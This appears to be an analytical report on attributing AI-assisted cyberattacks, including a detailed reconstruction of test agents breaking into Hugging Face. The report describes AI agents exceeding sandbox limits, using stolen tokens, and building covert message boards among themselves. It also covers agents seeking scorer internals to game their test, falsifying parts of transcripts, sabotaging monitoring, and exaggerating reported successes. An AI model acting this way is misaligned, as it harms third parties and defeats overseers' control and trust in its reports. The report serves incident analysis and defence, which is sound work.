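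The reason is clear from the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a result is under one explanation than under another. Suppose one model works quietly and an equally skilled one triggers every alert. If nobody responds to the alerts, both will finish. Success is then about as probable for the noisy model as for the quiet one, so the ratio is close to one and the result should hardly change anyone's opinion of how stealthy the model is. The automated controls complicate this only a little, because a control that fails to block an intruder can still record what the intruder did.

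The long runs would have given a security team many hours to notice the activity, but the simulation had no defenders, so it cannot measure how well a team would have used that time. Real teams do not always use it well, as the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The result does matter for evidence in another way, because an intruder with full control of a network can often alter or delete the logs stored there. If models can now gain that control over a fairly well-designed network for the price of a hotel room, investigators have less reason to trust logs stored only on that network. However, an intruder who could have tampered with logs did not necessarily do so, and AISI's published findings do not include any attempt by the models to hide their activity.

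A useful test of stealth would penalize activity that defenders could detect. AISI has said that its earlier simulated networks were limited by having no active defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts. Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will compare attacks from outside with attacks that begin from an existing foothold, but this addresses a different weakness in the test. To test concealment itself, evaluators would also need to give the logs of a finished run to examiners who do not know what happened and see how much they can reconstruct.

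### Why agents are often easy to trace

There is a good case that agents currently help investigators more than they hinder them. In TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026), people who defend the network at Black Hat, a large security conference, say that attacking agents try everything at once, including the decoy systems meant to catch intruders. Neil Wyler, who helps run the network, said, "They trip every wire." Their speed also gives them away, because no human types that fast.

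These people are experienced and are describing what they have seen, but their accounts leave out any agent quiet enough to escape their notice. The Black Hat network also gets far closer attention than most company networks, so an agent that stands out there might go unnoticed on an ordinary one.

An agent's transcript may also record much of its plan, which a human intruder would mostly keep in their head, unless someone deletes or falsifies the file. Agents make careless mistakes too. Rodriguez and colleagues saw their 2025 model invent command options and get stuck repeating small variations of a failed approach. Models have improved greatly since then, but they can still be careless. In one AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token, a kind of digital key, that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. Tokens left behind like this can also help investigators.

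The provider's records may also connect a request to an account. Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign, which it disclosed in November 2025, through activity on its own service. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring full agent runs, including the reasoning text, and it has extended its monitoring of users it considers high-risk. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matter less for attribution than for prevention, because a request that the model wrongly answers has still passed through OpenAI's systems.

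Attackers can reduce this exposure, and at least one group seems to have started making its agents less noticeable. Michael Freeman, head of threat research at the software company ServiceNow, told TechTarget that his team had seen a Chinese attacker whose software deliberately slows its agents to avoid detection while running conspicuous attacks elsewhere as a distraction. This is the only publicly reported real case in this report of someone deliberately using AI agents for stealth. It rests on one company's account, and Freeman acknowledged that security vendors have an interest in exaggerating the threat. Investigators can still examine a slow attack afterwards, but its traces are spread over weeks, so they need logs that go back that far. It may also be worth checking what else happened during the conspicuous attacks.

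### When no provider is watching

The argument from provider records fails when someone privately runs an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published the trained network for anyone to download. The developer cannot cut that person off. The person also controls the software around the model, so they can avoid keeping a transcript or can delete it later.

Martin quotes the NCSC as attributing part of the recent rise in attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller sells access to hosted models through its own accounts, so even a provider with complete records of the requests may be able to identify only the reseller. The investigator then has to ask the reseller who made the requests, and it probably won't cooperate. Stolen accounts cause a similar problem because the records lead to the victim of the theft.

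Open models are weaker than the best hosted ones, but not by much. AISI found in 2026 that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, between about March and June 2027. This is a rough estimate at best, since AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

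When someone runs a model privately, investigators lose the AI provider's record, which best connects a particular instruction to a particular person. They can still examine the victim's logs, the network records and the attacker's own computer. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so a user may rent it from a cloud company, which will have billing records. Investigators may be able to reconstruct everything the agent did but have little evidence of who told it to.

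### How strong the evidence is

The grades below distinguish between use in real incidents, success in tests, and claims that are only plausible. They reflect the public evidence as of December 2026, and those based on tests could change quickly.

| Claim | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes attacks faster and more frequent | The NCSC's observations, reported by Martin; the Hugging Face break-in | Strong: real incidents |
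| People seek AI's help in understanding detection software | Attempts described by Rodriguez and colleagues | Moderate: real attempts, success unknown |
| Agents can evade detection | About half of attempts in Irregular's evasion tasks | Moderate: success in tests, on few tasks |
| An attacker has deliberately made agents quiet | One researcher's account in TechTarget | Weak: a real incident, but a single source |
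| Agents can build their own attack tools | Zero Energy runs, reported by Constantin | Strong: success in tests |
| Machine-written code defeats attribution | No public case; other clues remain | Plausible only |
| Agents can falsify matching records across many systems | No public case or test | Plausible only |
| Agents can destroy logs before copies leave the machine | No public case or test | Plausible only |
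| A model that is good at breaking in is also good at staying unseen | Irregular's scores diverge; Zero Energy did not test it | Unsupported |
| Attacking agents are usually noisy | Black Hat defenders quoted by TechTarget | Moderate: real incidents, but only those noticed |
| Provider records can expose misuse | Anthropic's 2025 espionage case | Strong for hosted models; no help with open models run privately |

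## Attributing misuse when an AI model did part of the work

Investigators can still attribute an attack in which AI did much of the work, but some of the clues they have long relied on are now much weaker evidence. An analyst who still treats a familiar technique or coding habit as strong evidence may confidently name the wrong group. Other clues are as useful as before, and the AI provider's records are a new source of evidence.

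### From clues to a suspect

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) draws on interviews with investigators to describe how governments and security companies work out who was behind an intrusion. Technical analysts establish how the attacker got in and what the software did. Operational analysts combine those findings with information from outside the network to build a picture of the attacker. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows along the way, because investigators can learn from a log how someone broke in but rarely why.

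The operational analysts develop competing explanations. In a misuse case, the candidates would normally include the obvious suspect, another group with the same tools, someone imitating the obvious suspect, and an insider, whom Rid and Buchanan advise against ever ruling out at the start. If the attack ran through an account with an AI provider, the analysts need to consider both the account holder and someone who stole access to it. They then estimate how probable each clue would be under each explanation.

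To judge whether someone planted the clue, analysts also have to ask who could have faked it, how much effort that would have taken, and whether an independent record agrees with it. People believed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer until analysts compared it with the program it was supposed to describe. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language settings easy to fake, though investigators use both widely. They recommend that senior people check the conclusion for weak assumptions, and that in serious cases a separate team repeat the whole analysis.

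Investigators interviewed about attribution were unanimously sceptical of checklists. The quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skill, the time available and how careful the attacker was. Much of the most convincing public evidence came from attackers' mistakes. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used in an old post that included an email address containing his real name. Using a wide range of sources also matters. When intruders stole data from US government networks in the late 1990s, investigators attributed the thefts to Russia only after adding intercepted communications, human sources and overhead photographs of suspected buildings.

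### What AI changes, clue by clue

| Clue | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Servers and domain names | Mostly unchanged, though agents can replace them faster |
| Tools and techniques | Much weaker, because different attackers' agents work alike |
| Code style | Weaker as a clue to the person, but a new clue to the model |
| Language and writing style | Weaker, especially for ruling people out |
| Working hours | Weaker for the agent's activity, less so for human approvals |
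| Choice of target | Mostly unchanged where a person chose the target |
| Provider account data | New |

Attackers reuse servers and domain names to save effort, which links one operation to another. They still need both when a model does the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake local news sites that looked unrelated but shared a single hosting deployment, which led investigators to one account and a French advertising agency. Agents make it easier to replace servers and domains, so links of this kind may not last as long as they used to. A Russian espionage group in the same report had agents register domains and set up the hosting for its phishing emails.

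The tools used in an attack have always been better evidence of who was responsible in some cases than in others. Analysts linked the spyware Duqu to Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two shared code that almost nobody else had. AI agents tend to use widely available tools, which are weaker evidence.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five known hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) on two simulated networks, each defended by another AI agent. The model's instructions came from each group's profile in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers report that in all 20 runs the model began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was imitating, although their table omits the scanning for one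 run. Differences appeared later, and only on the less protected network, where 55% to 80% of the observed techniques also appeared in the imitated group's profile.

The shared opening is good evidence that early techniques won't distinguish attackers who use the same model and tools. The 55–80% figure is weaker evidence that an agent could pass for a particular group. Group profiles overlap, so a run might match several of them. The researchers also did not ask analysts to identify the attacker, and an analyst might have noticed that the imitations lacked custom malware and encrypted control channels. The lead authors' company, Alias Robotics, makes the agent software used in the test.

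Rid and Buchanan also treat anti-forensics as a clue, because an attacker's efforts to hide can reveal their skill, intentions and fear of reprisal. Balassone and colleagues saw no anti-forensics in any run, even though some of the imitated groups are known for it. However, the agent sabotaged monitoring software in at least two runs, which can also deprive investigators of evidence.

Technical skill used to help narrow the list of suspects, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned over a year, Anthropic found that high-risk users stood out for how they coordinated the AI's work and no longer for technical skill. Some requirements still limit the suspects. For example, the attackers behind Stuxnet needed real centrifuges to test it on, which a language model cannot supply.

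Working hours are harder to interpret when an AI agent did part of the work. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors pointed out that the group's activity followed the Shanghai working day and stopped for lunch. An agent doesn't need breaks, but a person usually has to instruct it and approve important steps, and the times of those messages can still reveal a human schedule. Investigators therefore need to separate the person's messages from the agent's own activity before drawing conclusions from the timing.

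Choice of target has remained more useful for attribution, because people generally still chose the targets in the 2026 cases Anthropic describes. It is less informative when an agent attacks whatever it finds. One Chinese-speaking group's agents probed government networks around the world, but its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China. An analyst who saw only the agents' scans would have misjudged the group's interests.

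Provider data adds a record of the attacker explaining what they want, which investigators seldom had before. But the explanation can be false, and the attacker may be using somebody else's account.

### Authorship of code and text

Analysts have long tried to identify programmers by their coding habits. The best-known result is an accuracy of about 94% in identifying 1,600 entrants in Google Code Jam, a programming contest. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) reports that such results do not carry over to students' coursework, and explains that contests suit the method unusually well, partly because entrants' styles change little from year to year. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) notes that accuracy also falls in real software projects, when there are few samples per author, and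 when the true author is not among the candidates. A malware analyst may face all three problems even when no AI was involved.

The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did, so samples from different victims may have little in common. Balassone and colleagues cite Google's finding that at least five malware families use language models to write or disguise code as needed.

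Identifying the model that wrote a piece of code is easier, at least in tests. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 97.56% accuracy in telling apart two closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, from programs written in C, and up to 95.40% with more models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy among 20 models. In these tests the classifier chooses from a fixed list of models, but an investigator may have code from a model that is not on any list. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that, with so many models in use, identifying a model's family is more practical.

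These results also depend on nobody disguising the output. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) found that methods that accurately identify the model behind unmodified text may fail after someone rewrites the text to disguise its source. Even a correct identification is mainly useful for deciding which company to ask for records.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) measured how much of a person's style survives in ordinary prose when an AI assistant rewrites a message to be clearer and more professional. They trained an authorship program on people's original writing, then tested it on new messages by the same people, before and after the assistant rewrote them.

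| Kind of writing | Possible authors | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15% |
| Work email | 20 | 71% | 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 71% | 70% |

The program could still identify who wrote the rewritten news articles because each journalist covered a regular subject, and it could recognise the topic. With eight original posts from each of 20 bloggers, it identified everyone, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about half, even as more posts were added. Telling the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not make identification much easier. The model that rewrote the texts was small enough to run on a home computer, and commercial assistants had similar effects. Correcting only grammar and spelling removed much less of the author's style.

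The program had learned only from original writing, so an investigator with rewritten samples from each suspect might do better. Malik and Awan also gave the program a complete list of possible authors, which real investigators often don't have.

Imitating a particular person's style is harder than hiding one's own. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether AI would do better. They gave GPT-4o samples of a real person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style.

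The imitations did not get past established methods for checking authorship. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected writing by other people, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary. Zeng and Nini tested only prompting, with a model that is now old, so a newer model or one trained on the victim's writing might succeed.

Together, these two experiments make a mismatch between a message and a suspect's writing less informative than a match. A close match is still some evidence against the suspect, though the investigator has to consider the possibility of a skilled imitation. If the styles don't match, the suspect may have used an AI assistant to write the message, as many innocent people do.

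### A worked example

Likelihood ratios can show how much difference the weaker clues make. As an invented example, suppose ten groups are equally likely to have carried out an attack, so the odds that group A did it are 1 to 9. Investigators then find three clues. The techniques match group A's, the code resembles its earlier code, and the attack came through a server it has used before.

Suppose the techniques are 10 times as probable if group A is responsible as if another group is, the code 5 times and the server 20 times. Provided the clues are independent, investigators can multiply the ratios:

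odds on group A = 1/9 × 10 × 5 × 20 ≈ 111 to 1

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. Here, 111/112 is about 99%.

Now suppose that all ten groups use similar AI agents. Any of them would probably have used these techniques and produced similar code, so the ratios for techniques and code fall to 1.2 and 1.5. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The same clues would now be less surprising if another group were responsible.

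Another group may also have used the server deliberately to implicate group A. The clue's ratio of 20 came from dividing 0.6, the probability of finding it if group A is responsible, by 0.03, the probability of finding it if another group is. The 0.03 accounts only for coincidence. Suppose that in 10% of the cases in which another group is responsible, it deliberately uses a server connected with group A. The probability of finding the clue when group A is innocent is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.03) = 0.127, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 4.7.

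| Assumptions | Techniques | Code | Server | Probability of group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no planting | 10 | 5 | 20 | 99% |
| Planting only | 10 | 5 | 4.7 | 96% |
| AI only | 1.2 | 1.5 | 20 | 80% |
| AI and planting | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 49% |

Planting evidence makes little difference while the other clues are strong, but once AI has weakened them, the attribution depends almost entirely on the server. Even at 49%, group A is far more likely than any other single group, each at about 6%. That may justify asking a hosting company for its records, but not a public accusation.

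Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that once we assume who did it, finding one clue makes the others no more or less likely. Techniques and code style may both come from the same model, in which case the second clue adds almost nothing to the first. An investigator therefore has to ask how probable the second clue is given the first. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, one clue with a ratio of 20 raises the probability to 69%, and counting it again under another name wrongly raises it to 98%.

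Multiplying the ratios for separate clues is especially misleading when the clues may be planted, because someone who plants one will often plant another. Suppose investigators also find a domain name connected with group A, with the same probabilities as the server, and that anyone framing the group plants both. Multiplying 4.7 by 4.7 would raise the probability that group A is responsible from 49% to 82%. But the chance of finding both clues is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if group A is responsible, and about 0.1 if another group is, nearly all of it from framing. The correct combined ratio is therefore about 3.6, which lowers the probability to 42%. The second clue lowers it because a framer would always leave both clues, while group A would usually leave only one or neither.

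Rid and Buchanan would object to using this arithmetic on a real case. They argue that nobody can calculate an attribution and that formal models can give a false impression of precision. Their objection is strong because nobody knows how often attackers plant servers. If the rate were 5% instead of 10%, the answer would be 60% instead of 49%. Investigators can still use the arithmetic to find which assumption affects the answer most, and check that one next.

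Rid and Buchanan advise expressing conclusions in words of probability and saying which claims are facts and which are judgements. For an AI-assisted attack, it makes sense to state confidence separately for the model, the operator and any sponsor, and to name the clue each judgement most depends on. Anthropic does something similar when it traces the fake news sites to the agency but says it cannot confirm which customers paid for the articles.

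### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

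Anthropic could see much that no victim could have seen. It had the attackers' instructions, including their false claim to work for legitimate security companies. It could also see thousands of requests, which peaked at several a second, and the points where a person approved the next step. From these patterns it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it had no direct record of what the attackers did by other means.

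Claude also exaggerated its successes to the attackers and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A transcript in which an agent reports a break-in therefore doesn't prove that one happened, so investigators also need the victim's records.

The published account did not include the evidence for the link to China, although The Stack quotes the company as having "high confidence" in it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He added that there was other evidence he could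 not disclose.

The hours, weekends and holiday all reflect one work schedule, so they should count as a single clue, and it is easy to fake. The schedule would also fit a private company in China as well as a government office. The choice of targets is better evidence of a state's interest. The overlap in infrastructure could be the strongest clue, but outsiders cannot judge it without the details. They have to rely largely on the word of a company that had excellent access to one part of the operation.

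Critics objected to the lack of technical detail. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so other organisations could not check whether they were also victims. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. This may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let the public check the attribution. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing such details can also improve an attribution, because other analysts can test it and add what they know.

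Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt when she told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would have been better off with a private model than with a closely monitored American one. She suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. Her argument was reasonable at the time, but it is weaker now because the 2026 cases include other state-linked operators who used Claude, apparently without wanting attention.

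### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical indicators for several cases, which answers part of the earlier criticism. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a guide to typical misuse.

Anthropic's attribution of the Russian espionage group is among the better supported. At least one operator spoke Russian, and the targets were mostly connected with Ukraine or military drones. Anthropic also judged its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to reach guests' devices, a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026. Microsoft's account is stronger evidence for the method than for the attackers' identity,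 but it comes from a second company with its own sources.

In an Iranian case, propagandists concealed their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that hide a user's internet address), but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. People also lie to chatbots, as the attackers did in 2025, and someone who expects the provider to read the conversation could invent these details. Anthropic also had other evidence, including official branding on the documents and public sources about the people involved.

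An estimate based on skill could have been badly wrong about the Chinese-speaking group. The group targeted about 50 organisations, kept 13 agents collecting material on a schedule, and found more than a dozen possible, previously unreported flaws in network equipment in a single month. An analyst could easily have taken it for a large government unit, but Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a security company. Their identities do not establish whether anyone was directing them.

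A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and media with AI accessed entirely through stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. The activist's software mixed its requests with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals stole a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. Before accusing an account holder, investigators need to check whether the suspicious requests came from the holder's usual addresses and resembled their earlier work.

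The strongest corroboration came from outside Anthropic. The company found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people in the network. Anthropic had records of how they used Claude to produce the propaganda, and the project had traced the station's funding to Wagner.

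## Tracing an autonomous agent to its operator

A person who misuses a model knows that they are responsible, even if investigators do not. But if an agent does harm that nobody asked for, there may be nobody who knows who is responsible. The victim knows that an intruder has been in its systems, and the operator sees a test that appears to be running normally, but they may not realise that the intrusion and the test are connected.

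This happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The victim, the operator and outside investigators have all published accounts, so readers can follow the attribution almost day by day.

### What the victim could find out

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system of agents that had taken credentials and reached internal datasets, working through many short-lived machines. The company had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on, and suggested either a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model with no such rules. Both suggestions were wrong. The agents came from an AI company's own test, a possibility that anyone investigating a similar incident should now consider.

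Hugging Face had very good evidence of what the agents did. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents had taken over a machine outside both companies and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, which gave them many of the attackers' commands. They then matched those logs against their own platform's records, which showed the effects.

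Neither record identified the operator. The outside machine ran on Modal, a cloud service, and belonged to a Modal customer that the agents had also hacked. The agents also used leaked or stolen log-ins. OpenAI (2026) later counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used in the incident. Tracing any of these accounts to its registered owner would have led an investigator to another victim.

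### Matching two investigations

OpenAI did not at first know of its own connection to the break-in. According to its August technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, dates this contact to July 16.

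On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems, but nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face. Staff connected the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and to a file stored on an outside platform that the report calls Organization 1. They traced the file to a single account there, which agents had used to stage their attacks.

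On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It also reported that, in its investigation, it had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. The server ran Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

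| Match | Why it counted | How it could have misled |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking the same ones | A second thief could have obtained them |
| Hostname | An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use an OpenAI server | Someone who knew the name could have planted it |
| Staging account | The two companies had each found it in their own evidence | Its log-in had leaked publicly, so others could have used it |

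The credentials alone were weaker evidence than they may seem, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution. A replaced credential had therefore not necessarily been stolen. The match became informative because Hugging Face had separately detected the theft. Even then, OpenAI's technical report concludes only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident, and the match supports little more than that.

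The other two matches strengthened the case, but the three were not independent. An outsider who found the leaked log-in for the staging account could have copied the credentials stored there and perhaps learned the hostname from the same files, which would explain all three matches. To rule this out, investigators needed evidence of the attack itself. OpenAI's transcripts showed agents carrying it out, and Hugging Face's records showed the same attack arriving.

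Hugging Face could not have completed the attribution alone, because OpenAI held the records connecting the actions to a model and a test. OpenAI could have found its agents' attack by searching its transcripts, but it needed Hugging Face to confirm that the attack was the intrusion announced on July 16. Both companies were willing to compare evidence. If the operator had been unwilling, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the police and intermediary companies.

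The alert on July 19 was also partly luck, because the activity that triggered it had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the activity that day came from a different unreleased model. Its agents had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of Artifactory. Finding the same key in two attacks is therefore poor evidence that the same agents, or even the same model, carried out both.

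### Signals that nobody connected

OpenAI had had earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for each other in Artifactory; one used a leaked Hugging Face token to look for a file | Nothing recorded in the technical report |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory; others used six leaked Hugging Face tokens | Around this date, one team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
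| June 26 | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Nothing until later |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | A monitoring alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An unauthorised account and signs of a full compromise |

Nobody had the whole list at the time, so the pattern was harder to see than it looks now. OpenAI reconstructed much of the list afterwards. Its staff originally had three sightings over about six weeks, and they could treat each as a local problem: an agent misbehaving in training, a noisy test, and a broken server. The responders on June 27 recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or understand its significance, in early July.

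The repair after the July outage was a sensible response to a broken server. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It resumed testing on July 7. Agents had internet access again the next day and a new message board by that evening.

OpenAI says it has no evidence that the use of Hugging Face tokens in May was connected to the July break-in, so investigating the token use might not have prevented the break-in, but it could have sped up attribution. If the people reading Hugging Face's announcement had known that OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens in May, they would have had good reason to check their own tests first.

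Hugging Face may have had an early clue as well. On July 10, the day before the agents got into its systems, some of their requests failed because they came from an OpenAI server and looked automated. Any log of those failures would have included an address belonging to OpenAI. The address alone would have been weak evidence, since OpenAI was a customer with ordinary reasons to connect.

### From the company to the model and the run

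The operator was clear by July 21, but identifying the models took longer. OpenAI first cited GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold to the public, and a pre-release model that it did not name. A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

The detail about the rejected requests comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI's offices for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board used from July 8. Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

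METR attributed about 95% of the attacking agents to the prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the prototype, so the split depends on OpenAI having labelled its transcripts correctly. METR could not test the labels, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

These percentages count agents and don't measure how much harm each model's agents did. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and others read protected data. The percentages also don't show that the prototype was more prone to attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and nobody outside the company can compare the rates without knowing how many agents ran on each model.

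Attributing messages to individual agents was harder. The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks, and signed their messages with them. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task chose a very similar name, and for a while METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Names were also easy to copy, because the agents posted messages by putting the text in the names of new folders.

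METR therefore looked for the tool call that had created each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, it traced 93 to an exact tool call and six to an agent but not to a particular action. It could not trace the remaining one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That slightly overstates the evidence, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%, but it is still a very high attribution rate for more than a thousand agents. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the searching.

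The result would have been much worse with METR's first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and could identify who wrote only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI identified the writers of six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

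The problem was the selection method, because a search for known steps finds agents that did what investigators already knew about. For the later set, OpenAI took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13, on either model, that contained the message board's location followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. This rule was simpler and did not depend on a theory of how the attack worked.

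The investigators also needed the order of events, but the transcripts did not record when each action took place. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

Once METR had established authors and times, it could follow the attack from one agent to the next. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 asked on the board about Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some the next day, probably on the orders of a third agent, MARB051. Early on July 11, agent 38148c also found a way to get private files from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first agent to run its own commands there.

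The idea, the order and the act therefore came from different runs. In this case the operator is the same for each, because OpenAI was running all of them. If agents from several companies had shared the board, investigators could have worked out which company's agent did what only by tracing each action to an individual run.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR found that they were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible and that a correct answer obtained in the wrong way would not count. METR based this finding on the agents' reasoning text and messages, which are the best available evidence of motive, although some agents had falsified small parts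 of their transcripts.

Nobody disputed whose agents were involved, but that did not settle the question of legal responsibility. Schneier, a security researcher, asked in August why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the case with the Morris worm, a program that escaped from a researcher's experiment in 1988.

### An investigation from public data

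Outsiders can sometimes learn a good deal without access to private records. In September 2026, a team at the cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations since March. The team used only publicly available data (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, *Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026).

Researchers found that agents were using a little-known German-language programming wiki as a message board, with roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the agents were its own. The agents' test environment should have let them read the internet but not write to it.

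The agents' workarounds created some of the public evidence. When they could not reach a page directly, they had public web services open it for them. One of these services publishes a report on each link it opens, including the addresses its browser contacted. Majid and colleagues read those reports, requests preserved in a web archive, and saved copies of wiki posts. In one post, from June 21, an agent asked other agents for Australian prescription figures and ways to retrieve them.

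From this they inferred that the agents' original task was to research public statistics, possibly as part of a test, but the agents had gone well beyond it.

| Activity | What the records showed | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Opening unreleased versions of websites | Agents reached several, including one belonging to Australia's health statistics agency, and some returned data | Any non-public data among what came back |
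| Looking for exposed files | Requests for configuration files and a backup at Climate Reanalyzer, a weather and climate site | Any success |
| Trying to make a database return extra records | Requests to a US Department of Education service on June 17 | Any extra records obtained |
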